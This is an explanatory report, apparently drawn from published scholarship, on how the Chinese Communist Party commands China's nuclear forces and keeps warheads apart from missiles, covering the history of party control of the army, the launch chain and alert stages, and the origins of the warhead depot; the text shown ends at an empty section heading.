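# How the Chinese Communist Party Commands Nuclear Forces and Keeps Custody of Warheads

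## What does it mean for a party, and not a state, to command nuclear weapons?

China has had nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964. The soldiers who would fire them belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and take orders from a party body, the Central Military Commission (CMC). Xi Jinping leads the party and chairs the CMC. The US government estimated that China had about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, and forecast more than 1,000 by 2030 (Zhao 2026, *The Bomb is Back*). For most of the force's history, the PLA has stored its warheads away from their missiles, in the custody of a separate organisation.

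In the United States, Britain and France, the armed forces serve whichever government holds office, so an election can change who may order a nuclear strike. China's armed forces serve the Communist Party, and no election can transfer that command. In 2025, Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese nuclear strategy, told ChinaTalk that it was as if the Republicans or the Democrats had exclusive control of the US military. The arrangement is 22 years older than the People's Republic.

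### Armies that followed their generals

After the 1911 revolution brought down the last dynasty, much of China fell to warlords, generals who ruled provinces with armies loyal to them personally. The Communist Party, founded in 1921, at first had no army of its own. It worked inside the forces of its ally, the Kuomintang (the Nationalist Party), until the Kuomintang purged it in 1927. The China Project's *The Nanchang Uprising and the birth of the PLA* reports that the purge killed at least 90% of the party's members. On 1 August that year, Communist-led troops rebelled in Nanchang, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) counts that day as its founding.

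Another revolt that autumn also went badly. Mao Zedong led the survivors to Sanwan, a village in Jiangxi province, and reorganised them, as the state broadcaster CGTN recounts in *The Art of the Party* (2021). According to the South China Morning Post, he wanted a party branch in every company, along with committees of ordinary servicemen.

A company nominally had only 75 rifles, so a party branch at that level put members beside the men who did the fighting. Mao (1928) told the Central Committee in *The Struggle in the Chingkang Mountains* that the party had previously had no roots among the soldiers. Even the troops of Ye Ting, a Communist commander, had only one branch per regiment, and they could not withstand a serious test. By November 1928, about one in four men in Mao's force was a party member.

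His report also gives an example of this problem. In July 1928 the men of the 29th Regiment wanted to go home to southern Hunan and refused orders. After a lost battle they set off on their own, and the regiment fell apart; barely a hundred men answered the next muster. Weeks later a battalion commander defected with two companies, and a regimental commander died trying to get them back. Yet the party's own provincial committee had backed the march south over the objections of party committees on the spot, and party branches in the companies could not hold soldiers to the party's line when the party itself was divided.

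In December 1929 the party organisation of the Fourth Red Army met at Gutian, in Fujian province, and adopted a resolution that Mao had drafted. Some officers believed that an army's job was to fight, and wanted to put the political departments under the military ones. Mao (1929), in *On Correcting Mistaken Ideas in the Party*, called this the "purely military viewpoint" and warned that it led to army control of government, as under the warlords. His remedy was for the party to discuss and decide all military work before the troops carried it out.

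The famous phrase came nine years later, when Mao (1938) said in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung* that the "Party commands the gun" and that "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party". He thought Communists should learn from the warlords' rule, "Whoever has an army has power", but should seek military power for the party and never for themselves. He gave Zhang Guotao, a Communist leader who had set his own army against the party centre, as an example nobody should follow again. The South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military* interprets Mao as also meaning to stop the army from choosing the party's leader.

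### One commission with two titles

Under Article 20 of China's defence law, the armed forces belong to the people, and under Article 21 the Communist Party leads them (*Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, China Daily English text, 2020). In practice, the PLA answers to the party and not to the state, according to *China's Updated National Defense Law* (Lowsen, 2021).

The Central Military Commission (CMC) also exists as both a party body and a state body. The two have the same members and exist in parallel so that one group can oversee defence for both party and state, as the Asia Society explains. The state constitution, in the translation that China Daily publishes, gives the state CMC leadership of the armed forces and says that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, elects its chairperson and can remove that person. Read alone, those articles describe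 a commander whom the legislature could dismiss. But the party's Central Committee picks the party CMC right after each party congress, before the legislature elects the state CMC the following March.

Under the chairman responsibility system, the CMC chairman personally has the final say over the armed forces. This rule has been in the state constitution since 1982, but the party added it to its own charter only in 2017. Holly Snape explains why the addition mattered in the 2026 essay *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*. After a change of leadership, four to six months pass between the party's choice of a CMC chairman and the legislature's vote. During that time the party has a new chairman while the state still has the old one, and if the two disagreed in a crisis, officers might have grounds to support either. The 2017 amendment gave the party's chairman the final say.

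The CMC chairman has not always been the party's leader, either. Snape calculates that different people held the two posts for more than a third of the time between 1981 and Xi's accession in 2012. Jiang Zemin stayed on as chairman from 2002 to 2004 under a new general secretary, Hu Jintao, even though Jiang no longer sat on the Central Committee. Holding the post did not guarantee obedience. Early in his tenure, Jiang had to fight two senior generals, the half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, for control of the army, the South China Morning Post recounts. The principle that "the party commands" therefore left open who spoke for the party, which is an important question for a nuclear force.

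Xi has spent more than a decade closing these gaps. The CMC's internal work rules are secret, but a Chinese journal article that Snape cites describes them. The chairman must approve troop operations and senior appointments and sign every document issued in the commission's name. Vice chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing on an inspection. Lower bodies must request instructions and report back, and since 2018 special inspection teams have checked whether they comply. When Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice chairman, fell in January 2026, the army's newspaper accused him of trampling on this system. Many analysts take such references to the system to mean simply Xi's personal authority. Snape argues that they also refer to actual procedures for passing information up and decisions down, though she leaves open whether the procedures work as intended.

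### Party officers inside the units

Below the CMC, the party exercises authority in the army through committees and political officers, a structure described in *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013). Every unit at regiment level or above has a political commissar, who leads it jointly with the commander. Battalions and companies have equivalents under other titles. Each unit also has a party committee or branch, where the commissar is usually secretary and the commander deputy secretary. The commissar carries out the committee's decisions, keeps discipline among party members and runs political education.

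Alongside the commissars, political departments handle personnel, propaganda, security and party discipline. Ambitious officers have reason to pay attention to these departments, which influence who is promoted and who is investigated. In a missile unit, the commander and the commissar can each watch the other. Both answer to the same party, so the arrangement protects against a rogue officer much better than against a divided party leadership.

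Taiwan turned a party army into a state one. The Kuomintang had political officers from the 1920s, and after its defeat on the mainland it rebuilt the system in 1950 to keep the armed forces loyal to the party and the president. After martial law ended in 1987, members of opposition parties could join the military, and a 2000 law put the defence minister in the chain of command. Taiwan still has political officers, Allen and colleagues note, but their job is now to keep the military loyal to the state, and unlike PLA commissars, they may not interfere in operations.

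### Who holds the warhead, who may order its use, who can fire it

A nuclear force has four parts: warheads (the explosive devices), missiles to carry them, crews to launch the missiles, and communications to send the crews their orders. Fitting a warhead to a missile is called mating. Until the two are mated, they cannot be used for a nuclear strike on a distant target.

Because the parts of a nuclear weapon are separate, power over them can be divided. Custody is physical possession of the warheads, with the duty to store, guard, test and move them. Authority is the right to order their use. The third kind of power is the ability to launch, with or without that right. Different people or institutions can hold these powers, and in several countries they do. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that British submarine commanders could still launch without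 any outside input, although they had no right to do so on their own initiative. It also reports that a Russian nuclear launch does not technically require the president.

China separates authority over nuclear weapons, the missiles and the warheads more than most nuclear states do. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, writes that authority to alert or use the weapons belongs to the leaders on the Central Military Commission (CMC) and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making group. The missile brigades have the missiles and the crews. In peacetime the warheads are stored in a central depot under a mountain in Shaanxi province, and they go to the brigades only on orders from the top leadership. She found no evidence of pre-delegation, which is advance permission for lower commanders to use the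 weapons if the leaders are dead or cut off.

### Always and never

Any state with nuclear weapons wants them always to go off when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. Tertrais explains in his introduction to the Sokolski and Tertrais volume that a force should disperse, keep moving and have authority delegated to it in advance if it is to survive an attack. To stay under control, it should remain in a few fixed places while the leaders keep the codes. Specialists call measures that serve the "always" aim positive control and those that serve the "never" aim negative control.

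Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that in a bad crisis a missile unit's officers have a 1% chance of trying to fire without orders, and that nothing stops them if the warhead is already on the missile. Suppose also that the unit has a 50% chance of surviving an enemy's first strike, and that the order to retaliate then has an 80% chance of reaching it. The unit would retaliate 40% of the time.

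If the warhead is instead kept in a depot under another organisation, rogue officers also need the depot's staff to join them. If that too has a 1% chance, and the two groups decide independently, the risk falls to one in 10,000. But retaliation now also requires the warhead to survive in the depot and reach the missile, which has, say, a 50% chance of happening.

| Where the warhead is | Chance of an unauthorised launch | Chance that the unit retaliates |
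|---|---|---|
| On the missile | 1% | 40% |
| In a separate depot | 0.01% | 20% |

For a single unit, the safeguard makes an unauthorised launch a hundred times less likely and halves the chance of retaliation. With ten such units, the chance that at least one retaliates is over 99% if the warheads are on the missiles, and 89% if each unit has its own depot. It drops to about 50% if all ten draw on one depot and the enemy has an even chance of destroying it or cutting it off, because losing that depot disarms all ten units.

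The "never" column also depends on the officers and the depot staff deciding independently. Suppose political turmoil has split both organisations along the same lines, so that the depot staff would help a rebellious unit half the time. The risk is then 0.5%, and the safeguard has only about halved it. Sending the warheads out at the start of a crisis would restore the chance of retaliation, but it would also remove the safeguard in the weeks when officers are most likely to be frightened or divided.

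Tertrais thinks nuclear states generally err towards "always", making sure that weapons will work when ordered. The locks on Britain's last free-fall bombs, for example, opened with a bicycle-lock key. China looks like an exception. Cunningham concludes that when its leaders had to choose between strict control and a force more likely to survive, they chose control. Her best evidence concerns technical use controls, which are locks or codes built into a weapon so that it cannot detonate without authorisation. A code can be sent with the launch order, so a lock gives much of the protection of a depot and slows retaliation far less. Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such locks in the 1990s and got none. China has probably acquired them anyway, through its own work or with Russian help, yet it went on storing warheads apart from missiles. That looks redundant unless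 the leaders care about control above almost everything else. But outsiders know very little about Chinese locks, and if the locks are poor, separate storage would still be needed for control.

### No first use

On the day of its first nuclear test, in 1964, China pledged to use nuclear weapons only if another country attacked it with them first. This no first use policy makes it practical to store warheads separately, since a country that intends to strike second has no need to fire within minutes. It also makes positive control harder, because the launch order must get through after nuclear explosions on Chinese soil. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that the military cannot change the pledge. She believes it constrains planning, because the missile-force teaching materials she has read discuss nuclear threats but don't set out a campaign of first use. Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official,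 pointed out in the same conversation that the civilians who can change the policy would take part in wartime decisions. Zhao is more doubtful that the pledge constrains planning. He cites authoritative PLA documents that contemplate threatening nuclear use to deter conventional strikes on strategic targets, which would violate the intent of the pledge, if not its wording.

### What the evidence is worth

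Nobody outside the system has seen China's war plans or its rules for releasing warheads. Researchers work from what the PLA has had to write down for its own people: officers' textbooks (some once sold openly, others leaked), military newspapers, memoirs and unit histories. They also use interviews, satellite images and foreign governments' published assessments. Textbooks are good evidence of what officers learn but weaker evidence of what leaders would do. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that even with the best intelligence, it may be impossible to know what decision-makers were thinking or how a plan would run in wartime.

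Official Chinese histories need careful reading because the party writes them about itself, so an admission of disorder in them deserves more weight than a claim of perfect discipline. As a small example, CGTN illustrates the events at Sanwan in 1927 with an oil painting from 1977. Mao's early reports were written at the time and are frank about defeats, but the 1928 report blames the worst defeat on men who overruled Mao while he was away. The editors' note to the Gutian resolution, written about thirty years later, credits the resolution with removing every influence of the old armies. The state allows mainly uplifting stories about the nuclear programme. Zhao writes that official accounts present the Soviet Union's withdrawal of nuclear help in 1959 as an undeserved humiliation and leave out Khrushchev's alarm at Mao's talk of surviving a nuclear war.

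Foreign accounts of nuclear close calls may also be unreliable. In the preface to the Sokolski and Tertrais volume, Sokolski asks how anyone can establish what the people involved intended when they may now have reason to embellish or lie. Even serving Chinese officials can be poorly informed. In 2019 the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department told a conference that launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands, would be incompatible with no first use. According to Zhao, the official apparently did not know that China was pursuing this capability.

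US government estimates are hard to check because Washington keeps most of the intelligence behind them secret and Beijing publishes no warhead count. The US government also uses the estimates to justify its own weapons and missile defences. The figures may still be right, and the growth they describe is so large that a fair amount of error would not erase it. But a total of 600 warheads doesn't show how many are in the mountain and how many are on missiles. Estimates of Chinese capability also go out of date quickly. In 2019 Cunningham judged that China was probably a decade away from being able to adopt launch on warning, but by 2025 she was telling ChinaTalk that other scholars had found the missile force exercising for it.

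## Who can order an alert or a launch, and how does the order reach a missile unit?

China seldom explains to other governments how it commands its nuclear weapons, but it did so in one paragraph of an April 2026 report for the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes command as "highly centralized" and says that the forces strictly carry out the CMC's orders. The CMC orders a higher state of alert when the country faces a nuclear threat. The report says China would strike back after a nuclear attack, but it does not identify who would give that order.

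The government's November 2025 arms control white paper, as published by China Daily, has almost the same sentence about the CMC. A 2008 white paper did name the force that would fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* quotes it as saying that the Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called, would launch "a resolute counterattack", alone or with other services.

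### The commission, the committee and the chairman

Cunningham writes that the CMC shares authority over nuclear weapons with the Politburo Standing Committee. She cites only one page of a 2015 book on the party's military reforms, published by the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The publisher is well placed, but one page is weak evidence for such an important rule.

According to Lewis and Xue (2012), in *Making China's nuclear war plan*, the Standing Committee decides on a nuclear response and transfers its authority to the CMC, which then sets the targets, with the committee's general approval, and issues the orders. But the article also lists a missile force operating principle under which the CMC alone can decide to use nuclear missiles.

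The two statements are compatible if the principle is an instruction to soldiers. A missile officer needs to know that he must obey the CMC's orders, but not what the politicians agreed beforehand, and a diplomat writing for foreign governments has no need to mention that agreement. But the official wording would be the same if the Standing Committee's role were only a custom, or if it had lapsed under Xi Jinping.

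It is also possible that Xi can decide alone, since the chairman responsibility system gives him the final say. The internal CMC rules that Snape describes almost certainly give him at least a veto over a nuclear launch. No public law settles whether he can order one without asking anyone else, and Cunningham writes that the legal framework for China's nuclear command system is unknown.

In ordinary times this hardly matters, because Xi heads both bodies, but it would matter a great deal if he were dead or out of reach. Suppose an attack killed Xi and left four of the Standing Committee's seven members alive. If the two bodies hold authority jointly, the survivors could perhaps decide with what remained of the CMC. If authority belongs to the chairman, nobody could properly order retaliation until the party chose a new one. Neither Cunningham nor Lewis and Xue name a successor for this case.

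### The regulations of 1967

In 1967, a year after the missile force was founded, the CMC issued regulations that put the force's development, deployments, movements and operations under its direct control, according to Cunningham, who cites a Chinese history of the force published in 2016. Orders were to go from the CMC to the Second Artillery's headquarters, then to a missile base, then to a battalion. By 2004 the chain reached one level lower, to the launch company. The other services took their orders through regional commands, which became the theatre commands in the 2015–16 reorganisation.

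For 17 years, the missile force could not fully operate the chain of command that these regulations described. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, delayed the communications the force needed. Chinese strategists and missile officers generally agree that the Second Artillery could not launch nuclear weapons without relying on other PLA units until 1984.

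Lewis and Xue report that the force received its first missiles with conventional warheads in 1992, at a base opposite Taiwan. Firing them also requires the CMC's permission, but a theatre command can direct them in a joint campaign. A theatre commander who plans to attack an airfield, for example, has to coordinate the missiles with aircraft and ships. Lewis and Xue describe liaison teams at the theatre headquarters, the missile bases and the battlefield. The battlefield teams warn the other services when missiles will fly and on what path.

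A nuclear strike on an enemy's homeland needs much less of this coordination. Only the CMC can command the nuclear brigades, so no regional commander has nuclear weapons under his command. This is a useful safeguard for a party that spent its early years fighting warlords, whether or not that was the original motive.

The separation is incomplete because each missile base headquarters commands both conventional and nuclear brigades. An enemy that bombed a base to stop its conventional missiles could also cut a link in the nuclear chain of command. Lewis and Xue warn that such an attack might destroy nuclear missiles too and push China into firing the rest. Cunningham is somewhat less worried. She thinks the two kinds of brigade probably shared a communications system until the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and that their systems have become more separate since, though she says the trend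 is hard to confirm from open sources.

### From Beijing to the launch company

Leaders have to know that a nuclear attack has happened before they can retaliate. The PLA began building a network to detect nuclear explosions in 1974 and connected its reporting centres to the CMC during the 1980s. A PLA glossary lists the signs of a blast that such sensors can detect, including seismic waves, radiation and the electromagnetic pulse.

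Cunningham sets out the likely route of an order after that, and Lewis and Xue add detail about the decision and the bases:

1. The Standing Committee decides on a nuclear response, and the CMC settles the plan and the targets.
2. The CMC sends the order to its Joint Operations Command Center. In Lewis and Xue's account, which is older than the 2015–16 reorganisation, the General Staff's Operations Department did this job.
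3. The command centre passes the order to Rocket Force headquarters, in the north-west of Beijing.
4. Headquarters sends it to a missile base. Cunningham counted six of these in 2019, spread from Liaoning in the north-east to Yunnan in the south-west. Their command centres are in hardened bunkers with their own generators.
5. The base sends it to a brigade, and the brigade to a battalion. Each nuclear brigade depends on a communications regiment to keep these links working.
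6. The battalion sends it to a launch company, which fires the missile.

The order can be short because the units already have the details on numbered cards. A card lists the target and its coordinates, the types and numbers of missiles and warheads, the height of the explosion, and the sequence of launches. According to Lewis and Xue, the missile force has hundreds of these cards and several tens of operational plans. A typical launch order, sent in code, specifies which battalions to alert, which cards to use, how long the unit has, and how the soldiers should escape after firing. Launch commanders have no say in choosing targets.

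### When the links fail

A chain of command with this many links is fragile in a war, so the missile force has a computer network with a "skip-echelon" function that lets headquarters send orders directly to a brigade, a battalion or even a launch company. If a bomb destroys a base, its brigades can still receive orders from Beijing.

An order from Rocket Force headquarters to a launch company normally passes through four links: headquarters to base, base to brigade, brigade to battalion, and battalion to company. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of working after an attack. The order would then get through 41% of the time. Adding a direct line from headquarters to the company, also with an 80% chance of working, would raise that to 88%. These figures assume that the links fail independently and that headquarters, where both routes start, survives.

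By Cunningham's account, the network took a quarter of a century to build. The PLA decided after 1973 that the Second Artillery should develop an automated command system, and its engineers first had to deal with unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing in Chinese. During a test launch in October 1985, they tried out a Chinese-character microcomputer that relayed the commander's spoken instructions. All units had the system by about 1998. It makes the force harder to cut off, and it also tightens Beijing's supervision because distant commanders can watch launch preparations by live video. Missile-force newspaper reports from 2014 indicate that brigade headquarters keep this network separate from their office computers and the internet.

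Each nuclear unit also has a basic, a reserve and a rear command post, with others as needed. Lewis and Xue mention further posts on trucks and aircraft. The reserve and rear posts have staff only when the force is on higher alert, so after a surprise attack in peacetime there might be nobody in them to take over command.

*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for the missile force, provides for officers to carry orders to missile units in person if every electronic link fails. This method is slow and works only on land, since a messenger cannot reach a submarine at sea. The provision shows that a cut-off unit was meant to wait for an order from above.

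### The stages of an alert

Scholars have published two descriptions of how the missile force prepares for nuclear war. The simpler one, which Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel set out in 2015, has three levels of readiness. Cunningham explains that warheads and missiles are kept apart at the first level, in peacetime, that units prepare to carry out a launch order at the second, and that they are ready to carry it out at the third.

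Lewis and Xue describe four alert levels and two firing orders, six stages in all. They number the alert levels in the opposite order from the other scheme, so Class 1 is the highest. The last column of the table is inferred from what units do at each stage, because neither pair of scholars matched the two schemes.

| Stage in Lewis and Xue | What brings it about | What missile units do | Likely level in Cunningham |
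|---|---|---|---|
| Standing alert | An attack is possible but unlikely | Follow their normal routine | First |
| Class 3 | Intelligence indicates that an attack is probable | Speed up launch preparations and tighten security | Second |
| Class 2 | An attack is under way, but leaders have not decided how to respond | Go to maximum readiness and await a formal order | Second |
| Class 1 | The CMC issues a formal order; the exact threshold is secret | Stand ready to fire, at the bases named in the order | Third |
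| Preparatory firing order | Leaders have chosen nuclear retaliation | Move to launch sites, or inspect missiles in silos | Third |
| Formal firing order | The CMC gives the final order | Launch | Third |

Class 2 seems to fit the second level best, because units at that stage are still waiting for a formal order and the political decision hasn't been made. It is the hardest stage to place, though, since "maximum readiness" could also describe the third level. If Cunningham is right that warheads go to the missile units only after the leaders raise the alert, they probably leave the central depot around Class 3. As far as she knows, the missile force has gone on alert once, in October 1969.

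The CMC uses a preparatory order to start a Class 3 or Class 2 alert and a formal order to confirm it. It then issues a separate pair of preparatory and formal orders for firing. Even at Class 1, the base commander is not permitted to launch without a firing order from the CMC. In a confirmed emergency, the CMC can skip the preparatory alert order and take the force straight to Class 1.

Lewis and Xue add that the attack behind a Class 1 alert could be conventional, for example a strike on missile silos or command posts, and that nuclear retaliation would be among the possible responses. Such retaliation is hard to reconcile with China's pledge of no first use, and they don't say how Chinese planners do so.

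Their scheme is also old. It comes from their 2006 book, and the Chinese works they cite for it date from 1994 to 2004, including a handbook on writing official documents at PLA headquarters and an article in the political magazine *Cheng Ming Monthly*. Parts of the procedure have probably changed. In their account, mobile missiles must drive to sites surveyed in advance, but Cunningham reports that at least two newer missiles, the DF-31AG and the nuclear version of the DF-26, probably don't need such sites.

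The Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses neither set of terms. It says that Chinese nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. This probably means the lowest stage of both schemes, but it could also describe a force in which some missiles are more ready than others. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think nearly all of them are stored away from their launchers. They say a few land-based missiles may go to full alert with warheads during exercises.

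### Locks and advance permission

The evidence that China has technical use controls is mostly indirect. In the 1990s, scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, asked for American help with such controls but did not get it. Cunningham's account of the request, and of what China did afterwards, relies on a 2001 Washington Post article.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs now says that China has used "reliable technical means" against unauthorised launch since it first had nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the scientists' request for help, since they would have had less reason to ask a rival if they already had good locks. Cunningham also believes that the missile force relied mainly on keeping warheads and missiles apart until the 1990s. The ministry may be counting simpler devices, or it may be describing early weapons as if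 they had today's equipment.

Outsiders don't know who holds the unlocking codes. If the codes are kept in Beijing, a launch order has to include them, and even a brigade with warheads on its missiles can't fire by itself. If the base commander has them, the lock protects against thieves and rebellious crews but not against the commander. Lewis and Xue don't include an unlocking code when they list the typical contents of a launch order, but their list is incomplete, and they describe the formal firing order as the core secret of the nuclear war plan.

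The 2004 textbook offers stronger evidence against pre-delegation than Cunningham's finding of no evidence for it, at least for land-based missiles at the time the book was written. It covers the situation in which a unit would need advance permission to launch, when every link to higher command is cut, and its solution is to send an officer with the order. Cunningham's finding would not prove much by itself, since a government might well keep such permission secret.

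### Does control really come first?

Cunningham concludes that Chinese leaders put control ahead of survivability. Separate storage and the lack of pre-delegation support this, because in both cases the leaders kept control by accepting a greater risk that retaliation would fail. Most of the spending on bunkers, fibre-optic cable and the skip-echelon network is weak evidence either way, because it made the force harder to destroy without weakening the CMC's control.

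But the leaders may have thought that risk was small. Separate storage is a disadvantage only if an attack comes before the warheads have moved. A leader who expects weeks of warning loses little by keeping them in a depot, and might do so with only a mild preference for control. The normal alert level in Lewis and Xue's scheme is based on the belief that an attack is possible but unlikely. The leaders' past choices therefore don't show what they would do if they came to fear a sudden strike.

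Some recent evidence suggests that the PLA now gives more weight to speed. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a 2020 PLA textbook that calls for rapid response and for land-based missiles on high alert but contains very little about false alarms. They also cite praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. Removing them would be a striking reversal if they guarded against unauthorised launch, but they may have been routine measures, such as extra log-ins on a computer network.

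*Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, concludes that China is probably adopting launch on warning. Cunningham had written that this choice would depend on whether the leaders changed how they ranked their priorities, so by her reasoning that ranking may be changing. A faster launch does not necessarily mean that more people can order one. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to let machines retaliate automatically, and in 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should stay in charge of nuclear decisions. Kristensen and colleagues add that Xi's purges of senior officers make it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times.

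All of this depends on open sources, which could mislead about how strict central control is. The party writes or approves the textbooks and wants officers to learn obedience to the centre, so the textbooks would stress central control whether or not sealed instructions existed in case Beijing was destroyed. The ministry's treaty report is meant to reassure foreign governments, so it too would describe tight control regardless.

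The scholarly accounts are not independent of each other either. Kristensen and colleagues warn that studies of China's arsenal often build on one another's estimates without the reader noticing. Cunningham cites a study guide from the PLA's National Defense University on when the missile force would go on alert, and Lewis and Xue cite the same guide on the alert stages. Where the two accounts agree, it may sometimes be because both rely on the same Chinese author.

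Advance permission to launch is useless unless the officers who hold it know about it and have practised using it. If brigade commanders had held it, some trace would probably have reached the newspapers, memoirs and manuals that researchers read, despite the secrecy, over several decades and dozens of brigades. A sealed instruction to a handful of senior commanders would be much easier to hide. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a brigade commander cannot launch on his own authority, but much weaker on what the Rocket Force's most senior officers could do if they lost contact with Beijing.

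## Why were the missile force and the warheads first placed under different organisations?

The organisation that keeps China's warheads, long known as Base 22, has earlier origins than the missile force. It developed beside the factory that built the weapons, and the missile force did not take it over until about 1980.

### A depot beside the factory

In 1958 Mao told an infantry school in Shangqiu, in Henan province, to find places to test missiles and to test and store nuclear warheads. The school's commandant, Major General Jia Qianrui, and its director of student affairs, Hong Youdao, ran the search for a storage site, according to Mark Stokes, an analyst of the Chinese military who tells this history in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume.

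China built its weapons plant, the 221 Factory, near Haiyan, on the high plateau of Qinghai province. Base 22 had one regiment to guard the factory and a separate unit, Unit 8122, to store the warheads near the village of Shangwuzhuang. At first the CMC supervised the storage site directly. The first tunnel was ready in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test.

Stokes calls Jia the father of China's warhead security. Jia's clearest contribution was choosing where to store the warheads. His survey also identified Taibai County, in the mountains of Shaanxi, as a possible reserve site, and by 1969 he and Hong had begun moving the central stockpile there. Stokes does not say who wrote the early rules for handling warheads.

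American intelligence gives some independent support for this account. A 1972 study by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes as *Discussion*, says China began building a weapons complex and a stockpile site near Koko Nor, the large lake in Qinghai, in 1959, and estimates that both were usable by about 1965. A 1971 US estimate, which Stokes cites, placed the central store inside a ridge about 22 kilometres from the factory. Stokes's Chinese sources include a 2007 petition in which retired Base 22 soldiers asked a county government for health care. Some of them blamed radiation for their illnesses, and they had little reason to invent where they had served.

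Storing warheads in a mountain tunnel followed ordinary PLA construction policy, so the tunnel itself is not evidence that leaders distrusted anyone. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the PLA's general departments told the armed forces in June 1961 to build all new barracks, warehouses and factories far from large cities, near or inside hills, and under camouflage. The CMC approved the instruction, which was meant to help the army survive a sudden attack.

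### The weapons builders take charge

In 1965 the storage site passed from the CMC's direct supervision to the National Defence Science and Technology Commission, the military body that ran weapons research. (Stokes gives this date in his detailed account, but elsewhere in the chapter he dates the commission's control from 1964.) Marshal Nie Rongzhen led the commission from 1958 to 1975. Logan (2019) writes in *Making Sense of China's Missile Forces* that the commission dominated decisions about nuclear weapons and missiles for decades.

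No leader is known to have explained the transfer, but there was a practical reason for it. After the 1964 test, China's leaders approved a plan to fly a live warhead on a missile, with preparations to be complete by the last quarter of 1966. The commission already had a missile test base at Jiuquan in Gansu province and a base at the Lop Nor nuclear test site in Xinjiang. Adding Base 22 gave it everything the test needed.

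The test took place on 27 October 1966. Xinmin Evening News (2019), a Shanghai newspaper, describes how the order reached the launch site. Nie had flown in to take charge. At five in the morning, staff at the site reported that they were ready and asked permission to fuel and fire the missile. The premier, Zhou Enlai, gave permission over a dedicated telephone line from his office in Beijing. Everyone then withdrew except seven men in an underground control room, including the political commissar and the chief of staff of the site's First Test Department. The chief of staff gave the order at nine o'clock, and the operator Tong Lianjie pressed the button. The missile flew 894 kilometres, and its warhead exploded over Lop Nor.

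Stokes credits this launch to the newly founded missile force. The newspaper's account of who fired is more convincing because it names the seven men and gives their jobs, although missile troops may have helped in other ways. The article was a patriotic piece for a national anniversary, so its portrayal of calm obedience is less reliable than its list of names.

If the newspaper is right, the warheads were not yet separate from every missile. The commission had warheads, a missile range and people who could launch missiles. It lacked a nationwide force of combat-ready missile units, which China had only just begun to assemble.

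### The Second Artillery

The party's Central Committee and the CMC decided on 1 July 1966 to form a strategic missile force, according to Xinmin Evening News (2024). According to Liu's *解读火箭军* ("Understanding the Rocket Force", 2016), Mao approved the force and Zhou Enlai named it the Second Artillery. *PLA Second Artillery Corps* (2011), by the Indian military think tank CLAWS, gives an earlier date, 6 June, which may be the date of an order setting up the headquarters.

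The missile force's troops came from the artillery. China had formed its first unit for ground-to-ground missiles in 1959, according to a defence ministry text in China Daily's *The Second Artillery Force of the PLA* (2009). By 1961 there were five such battalions, CLAWS reports, with the artillery serving as their cover. The new force took over the headquarters of the Public Security Army, an internal security force that the PLA had just disbanded. That headquarters had experienced staff officers who needed new posts, so the choice may not show that the PLA wanted politically reliable men to run nuclear weapons.

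According to Liu, the planners chose the name "Second Artillery" to conceal the missile force's purpose, and the missile troops wore army uniforms although they had no real connection with the army's formations. This concealment worked for some time. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that references to a "Second Artillery" during the 1960s had led analysts to speculate about a Chinese version of the Soviet rocket forces, but that they could not verify what the organisation did.

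Official accounts place the force directly under the CMC from the start, and the CMC's 1967 regulations made this explicit. The force was also separate from the military regions, the PLA's regional commands. NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, notes that Second Artillery officers, unlike officers of other services, did not double as deputy commanders of those regions. However, an undated profile by the Federation of American Scientists says the force became an independent arm only in 1974 and puts the General Staff in charge of its operations. The profile is hard to reconcile with the 1967 regulations, but the General Staff may still have handled much of the daily work, since the new headquarters had few means of commanding distant units by itself.

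### Missile regiments without warheads

Neither the Second Artillery nor the air force, whose bombers could also deliver nuclear weapons, had any control over warheads in peacetime. For several years the Second Artillery also had few missiles. *More Muscle Power*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, says it fielded about eight regiments by the end of the 1960s. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency saw no equipment at the missile school in Wuwei through 1969, and dated the first troop training on the DF-2, China's earliest nuclear missile, to between August 1968 and the spring of 1969.

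By 1972 the agency believed that China had deployed between 15 and 30 launchers for the DF-2 and about 15 for the longer-range DF-3, but it had no firm proof. According to its study, the main authority controlling the missiles was at the test range, where engineers tried out new designs, until it moved to Xi'an, in central China, in 1971. If so, operations were still partly run from the test range five years after the Second Artillery was founded.

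The DF-2 used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to fuel it shortly before firing. Keeping the warhead on the missile would have saved little time. Logan writes that the next missile, the DF-3, was the first Chinese missile with propellants that could be stored. From then on, storing warheads separately could delay a launch more.

### The handover and the long wait for independence

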